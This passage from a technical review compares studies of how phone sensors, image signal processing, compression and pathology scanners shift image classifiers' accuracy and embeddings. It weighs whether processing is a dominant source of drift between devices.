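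The brand made little difference. Averaging the published figures gives a loss of 20.1% for a move to another phone of the same brand and 19.2% for a move to another brand. Without the Galaxy S22, the averages fall to 15.0% and 17.2%. Phones of one brand were released at least two years apart and can differ in both sensor and processing, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. It does suggest that a test should model a particular device rather than a brand's general style.

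When Kim and colleagues trained and tested on raw images instead, the average loss for each test phone rose to between 31.7% and 56.4%, compared with 13.3% to 33.6% for finished pictures. Overall, the phones' processing probably made their pictures more alike, even though each phone processes images differently.

The raw-image losses still don't measure the hardware effect in the crossed experiment. Raw files from different phones differ in black level, brightness and colour balance, and even one simple ISP applied to all of them would remove much of this variation. A classifier trained on raw images is also a different classifier, with its own weaknesses. Version 3 requires raw images from every phone to go through the same processing before they reach the original classifier. Kim and colleagues had the files for this comparison but didn't report it.

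Their tests of individual processing steps don't show how much of the difference between phones comes from processing. The losses of 56.0% without white balance and 49.2% without the tone step are much larger than 19.4%, but changing phones replaces one version of a step with another rather than removing it. Kim and colleagues also describe these losses as more severe than those on raw images. But the classifier in the raw-image test had trained on raw images, while the classifier in these tests had trained on fully processed images and was then given images that were missing a step.

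### Five phones and two software converters

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues used five phones to photograph pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks on a monitor. They gave all the photographs to MobileNetV2, a small classifier trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%, but its answers for the same picture often differed between phones.

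Instability measures the difference between devices as the share of scenes that the classifier gets right in the image from at least one device and wrong in the image from at least one other. Scenes it gets wrong in every device's image count as stable. Across the five phones, instability was 14–17%.

Suppose a classifier is right on a share a of the scenes only with the first of two devices, and on a share b only with the second. The instability is then a + b, while the accuracies differ by only a − b. Adding devices can raise instability but not lower it, so a figure for five phones isn't directly comparable with one for two.

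Cidon and colleagues then tested processing alone. They converted the same raw files, from an iPhone and a Samsung phone, with two programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop. Accuracy was 54.75% with ImageMagick and 49.96% with Photoshop, and instability was 14.11%. These figures imply that about 9.5% of the pictures were classified correctly only with ImageMagick and 4.7% only with Photoshop. This is a real comparison of version 1 with version 2, except that it uses two computer programs in place of the phones' own ISPs.

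The 14.11% is close to the figure for five phones, and Cidon and colleagues conclude that ISPs may cause a large part of the instability between phones. Another of their experiments suggests that ISPs matter less. They took raw photographs with the iPhone and the Samsung phone and converted both sets with ImageMagick, so that the processing after the raw file was the same. If processing caused most of the instability, this should have reduced it sharply. Instability fell by only 11.5% on average compared with the phones' own JPEGs. The percentage is presumably relative, since they call the reduction slight.

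Both results can be correct, because the effects of processing and hardware on instability aren't additive. Suppose 20% of scenes are so close to the classifier's decision boundary that any change to the picture makes its answer right or wrong at random, with equal odds, and the answer for the other 80% never changes. Two versions of a borderline scene then disagree half the time, so instability is 10% whether the processing, the hardware or both change. Either cause alone seems to account for all the instability, but removing only one doesn't reduce it.

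The phone results partly fit this explanation. Most unstable photographs had low confidence scores, and the scores were nearly the same for right and wrong answers. In one case, the classifier labeled two shots of a water bottle, taken moments apart by the same untouched phone, as "water bottle" and "bubble". But instability was much lower within one phone model than between models, so random variation between shots can't explain most of the instability.

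A phone's raw files can already contain some processing, so the common converter may also have left some processing differences. The 11.5% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share due to processing, but it comes from the closest anyone has come to running the crossed experiment with real phones.

Compression also had a noticeable effect. Saving the same pictures as JPEGs at three quality levels gave an instability of 7.6%, although accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.5%. Using four file formats gave an instability of 9.66%. The data model of Oala and colleagues omits compression, so a test based on that model would miss this effect. The phones' processors had little effect. Running the classifier on different phones with identical JPEG files gave an instability of 0.64%, apparently because some phones decode JPEGs slightly differently, and there was no instability with PNG files.

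### What a monitor hides

Both phone studies used a monitor so that every phone would photograph the same scene. But a monitor produces all its colours by mixing red, green and blue light, which removes one of the differences between sensors.

Let r, g and b be the amounts of the three lights at some point on the screen. Phone A's three colour readings are S_A(r, g, b), where S_A is a 3×3 matrix that depends on the sensor and the screen. Phone B's readings are S_B(r, g, b). As long as S_A has an inverse, the matrix

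S_B S_A⁻¹

turns A's readings into B's exactly, apart from noise. Two spectra that only one of the sensors can tell apart may occur on real objects or stained cells, but not on such a screen. The phone studies may therefore underestimate the effect of the sensor.

Photographing images on a monitor may also distort the comparison between devices. The screen's pixel grid can interfere with the sensor's grid and produce stripes that vary with the phone's resolution and lens. Because the screen is flat, differences in focus matter less than they would for a cell on a slide. Some newer benchmarks use photographs of prints, which reflect the light in the room, but a print is also flat and contains only a few inks.

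### Two simulated sensors

In *ISP4ML*, Hansen, Whatmough and colleagues simulated a change of sensor by converting ImageNet pictures into raw images for two sensors. They trained a classifier on one sensor's images and tested it on the other's. With an ISP tuned to each sensor, accuracy fell by 4.3 points when the sensor changed.

The text gives the loss without an ISP as 21.8 points, but the table shows accuracy falling from 53.9% to 31.7%, a loss of 22.2. Rounding could explain a difference of only 0.1. With either figure, well-tuned processing removed about four fifths of the loss. This agrees with the results from the nine phones, where losses were also larger on raw images.

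However, the simulation produces raw colours that the ISP can easily correct. It multiplies each pixel by the inverse of the ISP's own colour-correction matrix, and the ISP undoes this by multiplying by the matrix itself. A matrix can rarely undo the differences between real sensors so exactly. The description of the simulation also includes no differences in lens blur. For both reasons, 4.3 points is probably too low for two real cameras.

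Whatmough and colleagues checked their classifiers on 4,000 real raw images, but all came from one sensor, so the check doesn't cover switching from one sensor to another. Accuracy on the real images was never above 15%. The text reports an average gain of 5.0 points from using the full ISP, but the gains in the appendix average 2.8 points for the classifier's top answer and 6.4 for its top five.

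The experiment also does not test the ISP tuned to the first sensor on raw images from the second. This test would be the most useful for separating the two causes, because it would show how much of the 22 points any reasonable ISP recovers and how much depends on tuning.

### The same tissue on several scanners

Pathologists can put the same glass slide through several scanners, which is easier than photographing a scene with several phones at once. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast-cancer slides on five devices. They tested 14 networks that turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a smaller classifier uses to make its prediction. Thirteen were foundation models, which are trained on very large image collections and have many uses.

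Most models' embeddings differed clearly between scanners, but AUC, the usual performance measure, stayed largely the same. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three tumours with some marker score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 on one scanner, and two without it score 0.4 and 0.3. On another scanner, the same five might score 0.77, 0.46, 0.36, 0.20 and 0.14. The order is the same, so AUC is still perfect, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the classifier now misses two of the three positive tumours. Thiringer and colleagues found shifts of this kind in the predicted probabilities, so the crossed experiment should compare scores as well as accuracies.

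Two of the five devices were the same Hamamatsu model, and their images looked identical. This pair provides a baseline for how much two units of the same design vary. But a Hamamatsu and a Philips scanner differ in optics, sensor, processing and compression, and finished images alone can't show which of these matters most.

Other collections of repeated scans have the same gap. They keep the tissue and stain the same, so they isolate the effect of the scanner but not of its processing. *SCORPION* (2025) contains 480 tissue samples, each imaged by five scanners. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues found that foundation models still give scanner-dependent results when they predict a mutation in lung cancer.

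*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) compares the effects of scanners and stains on seven foundation models. Its dataset covers 46 tissue types, 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. Given a small image of tissue, each model had to find the matching location among 256 candidates from another scanner or stain. The models succeeded 75% to 98% of the time across scanners and 56% to 83% across stains. Part of this gap comes from differences in the tissue itself, because the differently stained images show neighbouring slices that don't contain exactly the same cells.

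After further training on matched images, every model's success rate at matching tissue locations across scanners rose to more than 99%, including on pairs with a scanner left out of that training. The scanner differences evidently hadn't destroyed the information needed to recognise the tissue. But the test reused tissue locations from training, and matching locations is a different task from diagnosis.

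In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) left the foundation model unchanged and learned a correction for its embeddings from pairs of scans. The correction reduced the average distance between scanners' embeddings by 16.3% to 38.5%. The remaining distance could come from hardware, processing or a correction that was too simple.

### Blood cells from different laboratories

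Studies of blood cells find much larger losses when everything changes at once. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of 15 models, using one public dataset for training and three others for testing. Macro-F1, a score that combines missed cells and false alarms and gives every cell type equal weight, was at least 0.98 on the training dataset and between 0.25 and 0.70 on the others.

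They also trained a ResNet18, the type of network Oala and colleagues used for blood cells, but without pretraining it on ImageNet. Its score fell from 0.91 to 0.58, 0.26 and 0.10. Switching between the twelve pipelines had lowered accuracy only from 0.82 to 0.80. The larger drop doesn't show that processing is unimportant, because the twelve pipelines cover little of the variation in real processing. The four datasets also differ in patients, staining and microscopes, and one includes smartphone pictures.

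Sharma and Tapadiva also tried artificial changes in stain and colour, which didn't reproduce the failure. One group of models performed well on these changes but badly on a real dataset. A change in colour rendering is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the artificial changes may have differed from what a real ISP does to a raw image.

### Foundation models and ordinary cameras

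*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 general-purpose networks, including several versions of CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. The test used 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same scene, photographed once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the networks had to find its partner among other pictures.

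Every network did worse when the other pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One network's success rate fell from nearly perfect to below 85%. The networks sometimes rated a different scene from the same type of camera as more similar to the given photograph than the same scene from the other type. The older cameras date from 2014 or earlier and the phones from 2018 or later, so the pairs differ in lenses and sensors as well as processing.

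Ramos and colleagues tested processing separately by changing the compression, sharpening or size of existing pictures. When all the training images had one setting and the test images had another, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when the settings matched. The second laboratory's situation is similar, and the twelve pipelines showed a similarly small loss.

The changes were much larger when the processing was linked to the label. In one test, the training images in the correct category were processed differently from the test image, while those in every other category were processed the same way as the test image. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. A hospital could create a milder version of this problem by photographing most of its leukaemia samples with one camera and most of its healthy samples with another. A classifier trained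 on those images might partly learn to recognise the camera.

CLIP and similar models were the most sensitive. Ramos and colleagues suggest that this is because these models train with fewer random variations in the images, and a smaller experiment of their own supports this. By contrast, Thiringer and colleagues found that among the pathology models, those trained on images and text seemed more robust than the rest. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a type of model that is robust on photographs will also be robust on slides, or the reverse.

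### Is processing a dominant source of drift?

None of these studies includes all four versions with real devices.

| Study | Version 1: A's own images | Version 2: A's raw images, B's processing | Version 3: B's raw images, same processing | Version 4: B's own images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Single steps removed or replaced | No | Yes |
| Cidon and colleagues | Yes | Two software converters | One software converter | Yes |
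| Whatmough and colleagues | Simulated | No | No | Simulated |
| Thiringer and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ramos and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Newer collections of raw images don't necessarily help. *RAWDET-7* (Fatima, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) combines about 32,000 labelled raw photographs from five sensors, but the photographs come from four datasets with different scenes. A difference in accuracy between two sensors could therefore be due to one set of scenes being harder than the other.

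Oala and colleagues call the ISP "a dominant source of data drift". Their experiments can't establish this because they change only the processing, with no measure of the hardware's effect for comparison. The small loss across their pipelines doesn't refute the claim either, because all twelve use the same colour and tone settings.

The best evidence for the claim is the comparison of ImageMagick with Photoshop, where changing only the processing changed whether the classifier was right in 14% of cases, about as often as switching among five phones did. The best evidence against it is that giving two phones the same converter removed only about a ninth of their instability. The larger losses on raw images also count against a simple version of the claim, because they suggest that processing often reduces the differences between sensors.

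The claim is therefore reasonable if it means that processing can change a classifier's answers as much as a new device does, but the evidence is too weak to support it if it means that processing causes most of the loss between real devices. For microscopes, there is almost no evidence. The share of the loss caused by processing probably also depends on the pair of devices. The Pixel 2 and Pixel 5 gave losses of 1.0% and 5.7%, while the Galaxy S9 and S22 gave 50.7% and 21.9%, so a laboratory may learn little about one pair from the share measured for another.
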